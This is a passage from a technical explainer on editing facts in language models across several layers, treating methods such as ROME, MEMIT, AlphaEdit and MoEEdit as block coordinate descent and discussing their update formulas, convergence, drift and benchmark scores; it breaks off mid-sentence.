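# Editing several layers of a language model by block coordinate descent: passes, edit success and drift

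## What a model edit changes and how it is scored

Model editing means changing a small part of a trained language model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to some question while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Researchers developed it as an alternative to retraining that takes less compute, and most of their work concerns single facts, such as who holds an office or where an organisation has its headquarters. It is easy to write down what should change and what should not when editing a fact.

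A typical request comes from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022 with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara, and the request is to make the model complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow". The request has four parts: a subject s (Gazi University), a relation r (has its headquarters in), an old answer oᶜ (Ankara) and a new answer o* (Glasgow). The new answer is deliberately false. The unedited model gives it a lower probability than the true answer, so if Glasgow is the more probable answer afterwards, the edit caused the change.

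### The residual stream and the store of keys and values

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state:

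hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Each layer l adds its attention output aˡ and its MLP output mˡ to a running sum, whose value after that layer is the hidden state hˡ. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe it as the main pathway that every module reads from and writes back into. This is useful for editing because a change to one MLP's output is added directly to the sum and carried to later layers, although those layers also react to it.

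The MLP has two weight matrices. The first maps the hidden state to a longer vector, which a nonlinear function turns into k. The second, the down-projection W, maps k back to the width of the residual stream, so the MLP's output is Wk. Editing methods treat W as a store in which k is a key and v = Wk is its value. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model common in this literature, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W has about ten million weights. On this reading, any vector of the right length counts as a key, as Benz and colleagues point out, so the store has no separate slots. An edit that changes the value for one key also changes the values for similar keys.

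### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) alongside the dataset. ROME writes one fact into one layer. Newer methods have surpassed it but keep most of its parts.

ROME starts by choosing a layer through causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. The clean run processes a prompt normally. In the corrupted run, random noise on the subject's tokens ("Gazi University") makes the right answer much less likely. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector from the clean run. The resulting rise in the right answer's probability measures how much that vector matters. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, raised it by 6.6 percentage points at the best position.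 Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues therefore edited a middle MLP, at layer 18 of 48, and took the key from the last token of the subject.

Later work has weakened the case for using tracing to choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and applied ROME to each at a range of layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. Tracing is also unstable. Benz and colleagues got layers 16, 12 and 20 from three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer works best for most facts anyway. Trial edits at a range of layers are therefore a safer guide than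 a trace. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

Once the layer is chosen, ROME computes the key k*. It runs the model on the subject preceded by each of several short random prefixes, then averages the inputs to W at the subject's last token. It uses several prefixes because the same subject gives slightly different keys in different contexts.

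Next comes the value v*, the MLP output that would make the model say Glasgow. Gradient descent finds it while all weights stay frozen. The search puts a trial vector z in place of the MLP output at the subject's last token and lowers this target loss:

L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(o* | xⱼ + p, z) + β · KL( P(· | p′, z) ‖ P(· | p′) )

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the new answer o* after the prompt p, averaged over N random prefixes xⱼ. It falls as Glasgow becomes more probable. The second term, weighted by β, is a KL penalty that compares the model's next-token predictions with and without z on a prompt p′ of the form "Gazi University is a". KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The penalty is meant to keep the search from finding a vector that produces Glasgow by making the model treat the university as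 something else.

The penalty does not always work. After a ROME edit that assigned the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Published values for the penalty's weight, β, also differ. Meng and colleagues give 100, while the follow-up paper on mass editing lists 0.0625 as the default in ROME's code for GPT-J. The penalty is computed on one prompt about one subject, before any model weight has changed, so it cannot detect damage that the weight update does elsewhere. The gradient steps (at most 20, with a learning rate of 0.5) adjust only a vector of 1,600 numbers, not the ten million weights being edited.

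The weights change in the last step, through a formula:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*. For any other key k′, the edit moves the output in the same direction, by an amount proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′. This amount is small for most keys and larger for keys that resemble k*, such as those of other Turkish institutions.

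An exact constraint can require a very large update. Benz and colleagues used a single ROME edit to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. The denominator in the update formula was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range. Such collapses occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Recent comparisons mostly avoid them by using R-ROME, which corrects an inconsistency in how the original code handled keys.

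### Many facts at once

ROME's formula handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the exact constraint with least squares, and the resulting method, MEMIT, can write thousands of facts together. MEMIT also changes the target from an MLP output to a whole hidden state, called the target state. If the subject's last token reaches this state at the chosen layer, the model gives the new answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, a shift in the MLP output shifts the hidden state at that layer by the same amount.

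For a single layer, the weight change Δ minimises the sum of two costs:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ · average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary keys k

and the solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to be edited, one column per fact, and V₁ holds the values wanted for them. R = V₁ − WK₁ is the difference between those values and what the unedited matrix W returns for the same keys. C is again the second moment of ordinary keys, and λ is a weight chosen by hand. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) call the first term memorisation and the second preservation in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. They show that ROME minimises the same preservation term and differs only in making memorisation an equality constraint.

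### Why one layer stops short of its target

The softer constraint has a price, which is easiest to see with a single fact. K₁ is then one key k and R one vector r, the full change wanted at that key. The change that Δ delivers works out as

Δk = r · q / (1 + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ

Because the fraction q / (1 + q) is always below one, the layer's output moves in the right direction but falls short, leaving a gap of 1 / (1 + q). A larger λ protects other keys better but widens this gap.

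The gap is substantial at the usual settings. MEMIT uses λ = 15,000 on GPT-J, so the preservation term counts as much as 15,000 ordinary keys against the one new key. Averaged over ordinary keys, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, so q is near 1.1 and the delivered share is near one half. This is only a rough figure, because keys at the end of a subject's name are not average keys, but measurements on a related method give a similar one. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the requested change that each layer delivers at the edit key under AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that protects old knowledge by projecting the update away from the keys of that knowledge. On Llama-3-8B the share was close to 0.5.

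Lowering λ narrows the gap for the edited key but reduces specificity. When Meng and colleagues raised λ in the MEMIT experiments, the edited model preserved neighbouring facts steadily better and generated more fluent text, but success on the edited facts and their paraphrases fell. The combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000. Doubling Δ would close the gap for the edited key but also double the disturbance at every other key.

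The shortfall comes from the soft constraint, since ROME reaches its value exactly with one layer. But strict equality is harder to maintain for many facts. Gupta and colleagues derived a batched version of ROME and found that one of the matrices it inverts was often numerically unstable. They stabilised it by adding a small constant to the diagonal, which makes the constraint soft again.

An edit can succeed despite a gap. In the same study, both methods succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of single edits to one layer across three models, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one. Problems appear with larger batches. When editing one layer, MEMIT handled batches of up to 256 facts on Llama-2-7B, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, say the preservation term is why one layer often cannot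 steer the hidden state to its target, and why practical methods spread the edit over several consecutive layers.

### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Three scores have become standard. Each CounterFact record supplies prompts for all of them, as the Gazi University record shows:

| Score | Prompt | Counts as a success when |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
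| Generalisation | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Specificity | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara is more probable than Glasgow |

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the old answer, since the edit is most likely to harm those. Many papers report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one score is low. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead takes the ordinary mean, and it compares answers by log-likelihood per token so that long answers are not penalized for their length.

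The specificity score should be compared with the model's score before any edit, which for GPT-2 XL is 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts right. Meng and colleagues measured 75.4% after ROME edits and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Both methods scored 100% on efficacy, so efficacy alone would not have shown this difference.

The other common dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (1958). An edit succeeds if the right answer is the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than requiring it to be more probable than one alternative. Specificity is a much weaker test on zsRE because the control question is random and unrelated to the edit. The fine-tuning that nearly halved specificity on CounterFact lowered it from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE.

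It is also hard to tell on zsRE whether an edit replaced a fact or added one. *SUIT* (2025) kept only the items for which Llama-3 already generated the right answers, including those to the neighbourhood prompts, and that left 144 of 19,086. The model often begins its reply with words other than the answer, so the check can't reliably show whether it already knew the fact.

A high efficacy score can overstate how well an edit works in ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual scoring code feeds the model the correct answer's tokens as it generates, so that an early mistake cannot affect the rest, and then cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. Under normal question answering, average success on their own benchmark fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Much of that fall came from two methods that store edits in added memory,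 which scored 1% and 22%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, ROME and MEMIT dropped from almost 100% to about 88%. That loss is moderate, so the standard efficacy score is still useful as an upper bound for these two methods.

None of the three scores measures whether an edited fact also holds in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's associations work in only one direction, so a model edited to place Gazi University in Glasgow may not name it when prompted about universities in Glasgow.

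### One edit, a batch, and a sequence of batches

The same scores mean different things under different protocols. Single editing applies each request to a fresh copy of the original model and averages the scores over many copies. Batch editing applies all the requests together by solving the formula above once, with one column of K₁ for each request. Sequential editing, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines formally, applies each new group of edits to the model that the previous groups have already changed. A common version applies 2,000 requests in 20 batches of 100.

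Sequential edits are by far the hardest case because damage accumulates. ROME held up for about ten successive edits on GPT-J and was degrading by 32. Yang and colleagues found that average success across methods fell to around 10% after 1,000 sequential edits under realistic scoring. Meng and colleagues report a specificity of 73.7% for MEMIT on GPT-J after editing 10,000 CounterFact facts in one batch. Chen and colleagues list 63.6% after 2,000 facts in 20 batches. The two figures come from different papers and evaluation code, so the exact difference means little, but MEMIT did more harm with a fifth as many facts when they were split into successive batches.

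A pass is one round that updates every edited layer once. A second pass updates the layers again for the same facts, to close more of the remaining gap, whereas a new batch brings new facts with their own keys and targets.

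## Setting up the edit as block coordinate descent

Block coordinate descent is an old method for minimising a function of many variables. It splits the variables into blocks and minimises over one block at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling repeatedly through the blocks. In *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, Shi, Tu and colleagues (2016) attribute its appeal to turning one large problem into a series of small ones. When an edit is spread over several layers, the natural block is the weight change at one layer. Each update is then the kind of single-layer problem MEMIT already solves, and a second pass can correct errors left by the first.

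### The joint objective

Number the edited layers 1 to L from the bottom of the model upwards, and let Δˡ be the change to the down-projection at layer l. Each fact i has a target state zᵢ at layer L, the last edited layer. Write hᵢ(Δ¹, …, Δᴸ) for the hidden state that the edited model actually reaches there, at the last token of the subject. The joint objective is

F(Δ¹, …, Δᴸ) = Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − hᵢ(Δ¹, …, Δᴸ)‖² + λ Σₗ (average of ‖Δˡk‖² over ordinary keys k of layer l)

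The first sum is the edit loss, and the second contains the layers' preservation terms. Meng and colleagues state the first sum as MEMIT's goal and bring in preservation only when they solve for each layer. Combining both in one formula lets us check whether another pass has improved the edit as a whole. All the layers share the edit loss, so the more of the distance one layer covers, the less is left for the others.

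The same setup also allows other objectives. The edit loss can be the negative log-likelihood of the new answer, with no target state, and a KL penalty on the model's output probabilities can be added to the preservation terms or replace them. Each preservation term assumes that ordinary inputs reach its layer unchanged, but a change at layer 4 also shifts the ordinary keys at layer 5. The KL penalty accounts for such shifts. With these choices, however, F no longer has a closed-form solution for each layer.

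### The algorithm

1. Choose the edited layers. Compute the target states and, for each layer, the second-moment matrix C of ordinary keys. Set every Δˡ to zero.
2. Go to the first edited layer and hold all other layers at their current weights.
3. Run the edit prompts through the model as it now stands. Collect the keys K at this layer, and the difference R between the target states and the hidden states at layer L.
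4. Update Δˡ so as to lower F, and write the new weights into the model.
5. Move up to the next edited layer and repeat steps 3 and 4. The pass ends after the last edited layer.
6. Measure the remaining gap and the drift. Either stop or return to step 2 with the same target states.

Step 3 has to come before every update because, as Meng and colleagues note, changing one layer alters the activations of all later layers. This is also why they work upwards. Later updates in the same pass only touch higher layers, so the keys collected at a layer stay correct until the pass ends. When a second pass changes layer 1 again, the changes already made at layers 2 to L act on different keys from the ones they were fitted to.

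Step 4 has a closed form if a shift in one layer's MLP output arrives at layer L unaltered. Chen and colleagues point out that existing multi-layer editors rely on this assumption: contributions from the layers travel up the residual stream almost without loss and add up. Layer l then has to cover R plus whatever its own current change already delivers:

Δˡ(new) = (R + Δˡ(old) K) Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

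On the first pass Δˡ(old) is zero, so the formula is MEMIT's single-layer one, aimed at the target state at layer L. On later passes, the term Δˡ(old) K makes the formula recalculate the layer's whole change. Omitting the term would give an addition to the existing change, which is a different method with a different end point.

### An example with two numbers

The mechanics are easier to follow in a small example, invented here for illustration. Two numbers, a and b, stand for the changes at two layers, and the gap is 1 − 0.7a − b, so a unit of b closes more of it than a unit of a. The objective is

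gap² + 0.5(a² + b²)

and both numbers start at zero.

The first visit minimises over a with b = 0, which gives a = 0.7(1 − b)/0.99 = 0.707 and cuts the gap from 1 to 0.505. The second visit minimises over b with a fixed, which gives b = (1 − 0.7a)/1.5 = 0.337 and a gap of 0.168. In the second pass, a falls to 0.469 because b now covers part of the gap, and b rises to 0.448. The gap grows to 0.224, but a² + b² drops from 0.613 to 0.420, and the objective falls from 0.335 to 0.260. Further passes approach a = 0.352 and b = 0.503, with a gap of 0.251 and a² + b² of 0.376. Each pass reduces the distance to these limiting values to about a third of what it was.

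So the first pass changes whichever variable is updated first too much, and later passes shift some of that change to b, which can close the gap with a smaller penalty. The gap may therefore widen slightly after the first pass, which isn't a problem as long as the objective keeps falling.

### Exact solves or a few gradient steps

The closed form minimises over a block exactly, at least under the assumption that contributions add up. If F contains log-probabilities or a KL penalty, each visit has to use gradient steps instead, and the number of steps has to be chosen. At one extreme, *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training* (2025) trains each part of a model to local convergence before freezing it and moving on. *BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) takes a fixed number K of steps per visit with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser. It fine-tunes whole language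 models with transformer layers as blocks, and it discards Adam's running averages whenever it leaves a block.

The number of steps per visit and the number of passes are partly interchangeable. Twenty steps at each of five layers in one pass take as many gradient computations as four steps at each layer in five passes. But the results can differ, because long visits let the first layer close most of the gap, as a did in the example.

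Gradient steps also take a lot of computation when the blocks are layers. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Block Coordinate Descent for LLM Finetuning via Landscape Expansion*, note that each visit has to backpropagate through all the frozen layers above the active one. If the edited layers are 4 to 8 in a 32-layer model, the gradient for layer 8 passes back through 24 layers, and reaching layer 4 adds only four more. Taking one step at each of the five layers in turn requires between four and five times as much backpropagation as computing all five gradients together. Closed-form solves avoid this repeated backpropagation because they need only forward runs once the target states exist.

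Luo, Shen and colleagues raise a second problem: frozen blocks that are far from their best values can misguide the training of the active one. An edit starts from a trained model, so the effect is probably milder than in fine-tuning, but it does not vanish. In the example, the first visit set a to twice its final value because b was still zero.

### Updating in turn or from the same old state

The procedure above uses Gauss–Seidel updates, which update each block using the newest values of all the others. Jacobi updates use the values from the end of the previous pass, so they can run in parallel, but each update doesn't account for the changes made to other blocks in the same pass. Both are named after classical methods for solving systems of linear equations.

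This is a serious drawback for exact solves. From the example's starting point, a Jacobi pass sets a to 0.707 and b to 0.667. Together they overshoot the target, leaving a gap of −0.162 and an objective of 0.498, against 0.335 for Gauss–Seidel. The overshoot grows with more layers. If five layers each closed the gap one for one under the same penalty, each would set its change to 0.667, and the sum would be more than three times the distance required. Further Jacobi passes would overshoot in alternating directions by growing amounts. Gauss–Seidel converges in both cases.

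With small gradient steps the order can reverse. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, compared one round of each type from the same starting point:

loss(Gauss–Seidel) − loss(Jacobi) ≈ η² Σ gᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ gⱼ, summed over all pairs of blocks i < j

Here η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient for block i, and Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives describing how block i's gradient changes when block j moves. If η is small enough that the neglected terms don't matter, a negative sum favours Gauss–Seidel and a positive sum favours Jacobi.

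In the additive picture of a single edited fact, the sum is positive. Every layer pushes towards the same target, so once one layer has closed part of the gap, the next has a smaller gradient and takes a smaller step. In the example, one round at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the objective to 0.547 when the layers are updated in turn and to 0.523 when they are updated simultaneously. Updating in turn therefore helps mainly by preventing overshoot when updates are large.

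The better choice between sequential and simultaneous updates can also change during a run. Zhu and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on handwritten digits, an image classifier spread over several clients, and low-rank adapters for the language model T5-base. In all three, sequential updates had lower loss early in the run, but simultaneous updates had lower loss later. Over 500 iterations, their multi-step version of the formula correctly predicted the better method 98.0%, 83.4% and 97.6% of the time. None of these runs was a model edit, so they don't show when simultaneous updates would overtake sequential ones in an edit.

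### When the passes converge

If the layers' contributions were additive and the keys stayed fixed, F would be a strictly convex quadratic with a single minimum. Solving exactly for each layer in turn would then converge to that minimum from any starting point, because no solve can raise F and the minimum is the only point where changing a single layer cannot lower it.

Block coordinate descent can fail to minimize even a convex objective if it has kinks or hard constraints. Shi and colleagues give the example of |x| + 2|y| rotated by 45 degrees. At some points on its creases, a move along either coordinate raises the function, so the method stops before reaching the minimum. Requiring the layers to match the target exactly together would also stop the method, because no layer could then change on its own without violating the constraint. More elaborate schemes exist for such constraints,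 but *Hybrid Jacobian and Gauss-Seidel proximal block coordinate update methods* (2016) cites counterexamples in which Gauss–Seidel updates diverge under linear constraints. A squared gap with a smooth penalty avoids both problems.

In a real transformer F is not quadratic, because the output at layer 2 contains the product of Δ² and a key that depends on Δ¹, with nonlinear functions in between. For objectives like this, the usual guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and even that needs conditions. One sufficient condition is that the minimum along each coordinate is always unique. M. J. D. Powell constructed a smooth function of three variables on which exact minimisation in a fixed order cycles without approaching a stationary point. The survey *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) describes this example as fragile, since small perturbations destroy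 the cycle and a random order would be expected to escape it, but also concludes that no general convergence result for nonconvex functions is possible.

A common fix is the proximal update, which adds a small penalty on the distance from the block's previous value. Shi and colleagues report that the method converges in Powell's example with this change. In *Global Convergence of Block Coordinate Descent in Deep Learning*, Zeng, Lau and colleagues (2018) used proximal updates to prove convergence for deep networks, including residual ones. "Global" means that the method converges from any starting point, but the limit is only a critical point (a stationary point in a slightly wider sense). The proof also uses a relaxed objective, which treats each layer's output as an extra variable and penalises any mismatch between it and what the weights produce. This loosens the coupling between layers.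 An editor that changes only weights has no such variables, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

For updates to the weights alone, the closest result is Luo, Yu and Li's convergence proof for BAdam. Under standard conditions, each pass lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to the learning rate, to K and to the squared size of the gradient, so the method finds an approximately stationary point. The proof requires gradients computed on all the data, which is realistic for an edit because the data may be a few dozen prompts.

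*Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (Akiyama, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. It proves that block coordinate descent can make the training loss arbitrarily small in a network of any depth, provided that the network is fully connected, there are no more training examples than input dimensions, and the activation function's slope never falls below a positive constant. ReLU, a common activation function, needs a modified algorithm. Pretrained transformers don't meet these conditions, and a training loss near zero would not show how much the model had drifted.

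Convergence rates are equally hard to apply. *Convergence Rates of Training Deep Neural Networks via Alternating Minimization Methods* (Xu, Bao and Xing, 2022) derives them from the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) property of the objective, which is unrelated to KL divergence. The property's exponent measures how flat the objective is near its limit. The loss approaches the limit geometrically if the exponent is at most one half, and more slowly if it is larger. Nobody knows the exponent for a given edit in advance.

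An edit rarely runs for more than a few passes, so its behaviour in the limit matters less than whether each update lowers the true F. The closed-form update can raise F when its assumption fails badly. A safeguard is to compute F after each visit and shrink or reject any update that raised it. This requires another forward run.

### Experts as blocks in MoEEdit

The convex guarantee does hold for the problem that one published editor, *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), solves at a layer. *MoEEdit* edits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many parallel MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts and adds up their outputs with weights gᵢₙ. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active for any token. The blocks in *MoEEdit* are the experts inside a layer, not the layers, so each pass cycles through the experts.

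The difference is important for convergence. Experts in the same layer work side by side on the same input, so changing one leaves the keys of the others as they were. The objective

Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Σₙ gᵢₙ(Wₙkᵢₙ + Δₙk̃ᵢₙ)‖² + λ Σₙ ‖Δₙ‖²

is therefore a strictly convex quadratic. Here vᵢ is the output wanted from the layer for fact i, kᵢₙ is the key at expert n, and k̃ᵢₙ is the same key after a projection that removes directions used by text the edit should leave alone. The projection does the work of a preservation term. It also keeps the inputs to later routers stable, so that they continue to choose mostly the same experts.

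The method updates one expert at a time, in random order, and skips experts that are inactive for the current facts. Each update fits that expert's change to the part of the target that the other experts don't account for. Solving for all the experts at once would give the same optimum but requires a matrix that grows with the number of experts. In a synthetic test, this joint solve became infeasible beyond about 60 experts, while the block method's running time stayed nearly constant up to 128.

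Gu and colleagues found that the error falls fast and that at most about 10 passes are enough. They used 4 passes on layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 on layer 5 of GPT-OSS-20B. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50, the Qwen model scored 99.3% on efficacy, 94.1% on generalisation and 81.0% on specificity, down from 84.5% before editing. GPT-OSS-20B reached 95.9% on efficacy but only 44.1% on generalisation, less than ordinary fine-tuning achieved. More passes would probably not fix that, because the solver was already close to the optimum of its objective.

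The figure of 10 passes is at best a rough guide when the blocks are layers. Layers act one after another, so each pass changes the problem to be solved in the next.

### Fixed and moving references

So far the penalty has measured the total change since the original model, which makes the original model a fixed reference. An editor can also penalise only the new change that each pass makes. The reference is then the model as it stood before the current pass, and it moves with every pass. In the closed form this amounts to leaving out Δˡ(old) K and adding the result to the existing change:

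Δˡ(new) = Δˡ(old) + R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is easy to do by accident, simply by running a one-pass editor again on its own output. The two-number example shows the consequences:

| | Gap, fixed reference | a² + b², fixed reference | Gap, moving reference | a² + b², moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0.168 | 0.613 | 0.168 | 0.613 |
| After pass 2 | 0.224 | 0.420 | 0.028 | 0.837 |
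| Limit | 0.251 | 0.376 | 0 | 0.887 |

The first pass is the same whether the reference is fixed or moving, because the reference starts as the original model. If we measure drift by a² + b², later passes reduce it with a fixed reference and increase it with a moving one.

The moving penalty is weak because it restarts from zero on each pass. In the second pass, a² + b² rises by 0.224, but the squares of the new changes add up to only 0.017. As the passes go on, the new changes shrink and the penalty shrinks with them, so it doesn't stop the gap from closing completely. The edit ends with a² + b² at 0.887, although the gap can be closed with as little as 0.671. Visiting b before a would give 0.723, so the order of the layers affects where the edit ends up under a moving reference. Under a fixed reference, the limit is the same for either order, at least in the convex case.

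MoEEdit penalises the total change to each expert within a batch, and its solver behaves as in the fixed-reference columns of the table. In the synthetic test, larger values of λ left a higher error that further passes did not remove.

A KL penalty involves the same choice, since it can compare the edited model's outputs with those of the original model or of the model before the current pass. The two references can also be combined. Zeng and colleagues use both a fixed penalty on the weights and a proximal penalty on the change since the last pass. The proximal penalty steadies each update and fades as the updates shrink, while the fixed penalty continues to limit the total change. Using both is safer than using a moving reference alone when an edit runs for several passes.

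## The usual method makes one pass and stops short

Most multi-layer editors go through the edited layers once, from the shallowest to the deepest. Meng and colleagues established this procedure with MEMIT in 2022, and AlphaEdit and many later methods kept it. It resembles the first pass of block coordinate descent, except that each layer's update is meant to cover only a share of the remaining distance to the target state. On Llama-3-8B, about a third of the initial distance remains when the pass ends.

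### MEMIT's pass

MEMIT computes one target hidden state per fact, at the deepest edited layer. On GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, so the target is for layer 8. It finds the target with 25 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5, and caps the norm of the change at three quarters of the original hidden state's norm.

Then the pass begins. As in the algorithm of the previous section, MEMIT collects new keys and measures the gap again before each update. If z is the target state and h is the hidden state that the model now reaches at the deepest layer, MEMIT requests this change from the j-th of L edited layers:

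r = (z − h) / (L − j + 1)

With five edited layers, MEMIT assigns the first layer a fifth of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, the third a third, the fourth half, and the last all the rest. At each layer, it solves the single-layer least-squares problem for that share, writes the result into the model and moves up to the next layer. If every update achieved its full share, each would cover a fifth of the original gap and the gap would close. Meng and colleagues spread the change evenly because earlier work had found that small weight changes make edits more robust.

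MEMIT aims all the shares for a fact at the same target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the choice of layer affects only the length of the requested change, not its direction. MEMIT does not compute which direction would work best at an individual layer, such as layer 3.

The pass also takes less time than finding the target states. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, updating all six layers took 0.9 hours and the target search took 6.5 hours, although the search handled facts one at a time and could have run them in parallel.

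### AlphaEdit's version

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changed how each layer's update is computed but kept the same pass. *MetaKE* (2026) describes AlphaEdit-style editors as using the same shares and the same fresh forward run before each layer.

AlphaEdit is meant to stop an edit from changing the outputs for old knowledge at all. Fang and colleagues collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01. These are directions that ordinary keys hardly use. P is the projection onto them, so an update of the form ΔP has almost no effect on ordinary keys. The objective no longer needs a separate preservation term for them:

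‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier batches. The solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one fact with key k and no earlier batches, the change delivered at that key works out as

ΔPk = r · s / (1 + s), where s = ‖Pk‖²

This shortfall has the same form as MEMIT's. The term ‖ΔP‖², which Fang and colleagues added for stability, shrinks the update much as the preservation term did in MEMIT. The projection increases the shortfall by removing part of the key. If the projected key has length 1, the layer produces exactly half of its share of the change.

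*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats MEMIT and AlphaEdit as cases of one objective that weights new and old facts separately. MEMIT uses finite weights, and AlphaEdit corresponds to the limit as the weight on old facts goes to infinity.

AlphaEdit helps most with sequential edits. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 on Llama-3-8B, it scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalisation and 67.9% on specificity. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. On GPT-J, both methods had efficacy near 99%, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was specificity, at 75.5% against 63.6%. But in a run of 10,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B, both methods broke down after about 2,000, while solving for all 10,000 facts in one batch still worked.

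### How the pass differs from block coordinate descent

An ordinary block update is meant to close the whole remaining gap, whereas each update in MEMIT and AlphaEdit is meant to close a share of it. Both methods also update each layer only once, so an earlier update stays the same size even if a later one makes it unnecessarily large.

The shares are a sensible substitute for repeated passes if the layers' contributions simply add up. In the two-number example from the previous section, a first visit that aims at half the gap gives a = 0.354, and a second visit that aims at the rest gives b = 0.502. The joint minimum, which ordinary block coordinate descent approaches over several passes, is at a = 0.352 and b = 0.503. The match is this close partly by luck. If both numbers closed the gap one for one, a single pass with shares would bring the objective to 0.204, compared with 0.259 after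 an ordinary first pass and 0.200 at the minimum.

So a single pass that gives each layer a share of the change can come close to the best joint edit if each layer's change passes through the later layers unaltered, but this doesn't happen in a real transformer.

### A third of the gap remains

Chen and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.33 for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact facts and editing layers 4 to 8. They say that for the gap to close, each layer has to deliver its full share at the edit key, and the change has to reach layer 8 unaltered, without interference from the other facts in the batch.

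The first condition fails because each layer delivers only about half of its share. Suppose for a moment that nothing is lost on the way up. The first layer then covers half of a fifth, which leaves 0.9 of the gap. The second covers half of a quarter of that, and so on:

0.9 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.246

Layer 8 alone covers 0.246 of the original distance, more than layers 4 and 5 together. In this simplified setting, even the best joint edit would leave a gap of one sixth of that distance. A layer that makes half of any requested change behaves as if its penalty equalled the square of its change, and minimising gap² plus five such penalties gives one sixth. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the preservation penalties, and further passes with a fixed reference would not remove it.

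The measured gap is larger than 0.246, partly because some of the change made at earlier layers is lost before it reaches layer 8. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in one batch. For each layer, they compared the direction of the change made there with that of its effect at layer 8. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles.

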